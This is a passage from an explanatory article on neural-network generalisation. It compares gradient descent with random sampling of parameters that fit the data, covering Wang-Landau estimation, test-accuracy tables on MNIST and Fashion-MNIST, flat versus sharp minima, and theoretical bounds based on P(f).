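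min(1, g(old A, old Q) / g(new A, new Q)).

For example, if the current estimate of g is 1,000,000 for the old combination and 10,000 for the new one, the algorithm always accepts the move, but it accepts the reverse move only one time in 100. With the correct values of g, the walk would visit every combination equally often.

The algorithm estimates g during the walk, starting with the same value everywhere. After each step, it multiplies the estimate for the current combination by a factor, at first about 2.718, which makes a return less likely. Once the visits are spread almost evenly, it replaces the factor with its square root and starts a new tally of visits. Pakman and colleagues stopped after the factor had fallen to about 1.000008. The result gives only the relative sizes of the counts, which is enough to find the most common test accuracy among settings that fit.

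A single walk could take too long to cover the whole range of accuracies. In the replica-exchange version, several walks cover small, overlapping ranges and sometimes swap settings. The researchers then shifted the separate curves to match where they overlap. They also limited the search to settings with at most five training errors and to a band of test accuracies ten percentage points wide around the peak. Even so, the slowest case took 645 hours, with almost a billion steps per walk.

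### The gap at 30, 300 and 600 images

The base network had one convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, and two fully connected layers. The deeper version had a second convolutional layer, and the wider one had twice as many hidden units. Pakman and colleagues also trained the same networks by gradient descent using BinaryConnect, a method for networks with two-valued weights. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, first for random sampling and then for gradient descent on the full training set. Guessing would score 10%.

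| Images and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

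Gradient descent outperformed random sampling in all 18 cases, but its lead shrank from 21–30 points with 30 examples to 5–14 points with 600. The researchers also ran SGD with small batches, bringing the total to 12 comparisons at each size. The gap shrank in all 12 between 30 and 300 examples, and in 8 between 300 and 600.

The counts also became more concentrated around the most common test accuracy as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues interpret this as a change in what determines accuracy. In their view, the networks that fit a small training set vary widely and training reaches unusually good ones, but the choice among them matters less as more data makes them more alike.

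How much gradient descent's advantage shrinks with more training examples depends on the measure. With 30 examples, random sampling made 1.7 times as many test errors as gradient descent for the base network on MNIST, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. This ratio also rose for the other two networks on MNIST but fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. The gap on MNIST therefore shrank partly because both methods made fewer errors.

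The amount of data may also not explain the whole conflict between the earlier studies. Yang and colleagues generally found that typical networks did better than SGD, whereas Pakman and colleagues found gradient training still at least five points ahead with 600 examples. To explain the conflict, more data would have to reverse this gap, not just shrink it. The two studies also used different networks and different kinds of weights, and Pakman and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ from ordinary ones with continuous weights. SGD's results depend on its setup too, as Peleg and Hein showed.

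### Good solutions that are hard to find

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Raymond Fan, Bryce Sandlund and Lin Myat Ko trained networks on different amounts of correctly labelled data, then used only a small part of that data to compare the volumes around the resulting solutions. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, so training on those 60 could in principle have found it.

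In practice, larger regions don't necessarily contain more accurate networks. Fully connected networks trained on 60 images averaged 67.5% accuracy on the test images, and those trained on all 60,000 averaged 97.7%. When the researchers measured the loss on 60 images, the more accurate networks were in much smaller regions. The same happened on CIFAR-10. With so little training data, gradient descent reached large regions, but the best solutions were in small, sharp ones.

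Adding training examples shrinks almost every region, but the regions around solutions from small training sets shrink fastest, because these networks get many of the new images wrong. A region that was relatively small can then become the largest of those compared. On MNIST, the longest distance from a solution to the edge of its region fell roughly as the number of training images to the power −0.18, or to about 28% of its original length between 60 and 60,000 images. In a network with 1,000 parameters, that would reduce the volume by a factor of about 10^550.

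The weights of functions change in a similar way. In the perceptron example, random parameters compute "x1" with probability 2.7%, whatever the data are. Among the parameter settings that fit the data, the share that compute "x1" rises from 2.7% before any examples to 5.4% after 111→1, 6.7% after 110→1 and 32% after 011→0, because each example rules out settings that compute other functions.

A small region does not by itself mean that a network generalises well. Adding even a few mislabelled images, about 3% of the number in the original training set, also made the regions noticeably smaller, and those networks generalised worse. With the training set fixed, networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation had larger regions and slightly better accuracy.

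The pattern had exceptions on modular arithmetic and on a task with points arranged in a spiral, where the solution that training found was not always the largest once the training set was big enough. The researchers suggest that many small regions might together have more volume than a few large ones, but they can't check this because their method measures one region at a time. They also measured volume along random directions without the refinements that Scherlis and Belrose had introduced.

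Another surprise was that the volume around a small network's solution fell steadily during grokking, as the network went from memorising modular sums to generalising. Han and colleagues had found that relative flatness improved at that stage in a transformer, so the two measures of flatness can change in opposite directions.

### Why a random solution might generalise

Theorists have tried to prove when guess and check should work. If random parameters compute the target function with probability p, guess and check stops after at most about 1/p draws on average, because any draw that computes the target fits the data. Pakman and colleagues explain that one can therefore treat the method as a search through a class of roughly 1/p functions and apply the finite-class bound.

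A target function can have a reasonably large p in a large network if a small network can also compute it. Suppose the small network has 10 units per layer and the large one has 1,000. In each layer of the large network, 10 units can copy the small network if their weights from the other 990 units in the previous layer are zero. This fixes 10,000 of the million weights between two layers. The rest can take any values, because the units they feed don't affect the output. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) uses this kind of argument for weights restricted to a finite set of values.

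With continuous weights, the chance of drawing 10,000 exact values is zero. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) solves this by letting each fixed weight vary slightly and limiting how far the resulting errors can grow from layer to layer. For a small network of width w and depth d inside a large one of width W and depth D, the paper proves that a random network that fits n examples has error of at most wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. It also proves a weaker bound that allows some labels to be wrong.

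The theorem applies to weights drawn uniformly at random within fixed limits, so it doesn't depend on an optimiser. But it requires a lot of data. If w is 10, d is 3, W is 1,000 and D is 10, then wdWD is 300,000, far more than the 600 examples in the largest of Pakman and colleagues' experiments. The theorem also makes an assumption about the target, namely that a small network can explain the data.

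### When P(f) can explain the result of training

The probability that training produces a consistent function f can be written as

[P(f)/P(S)] × s(f),

where s(f) is how many times more often training produces f than guess and check does. If s(f) is close to 1 for every function, training behaves like random sampling and P(f) explains which functions it finds. Chris Mingard and colleagues argued in 2021 that SGD comes close to this, but Peleg and Hein object that the argument relies on an approximation for infinitely wide networks.

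P(f) can explain a large part of a network's accuracy even when s(f) varies. With 30 examples, random sampling achieved 38% of gradient descent's improvement over guessing for the base network on MNIST, and this rose to 83% with 600 examples. Pakman and colleagues add that the volume hypothesis is not a basic explanation, because whether a function generalises well depends on both the target and the network. They regard large volumes of good solutions as a consequence of simplicity bias when the target is simple.

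The remaining difference must come from s(f). In Peleg and Hein's test with 16 images, the consistent functions and their P(f) were the same for both methods, but properly initialised SGD made less than a quarter as many test errors as random sampling. No count of those functions, weighted or not, can explain this difference. The difference also changed with the scale of SGD's starting weights, which has no effect on P(f) in these networks.
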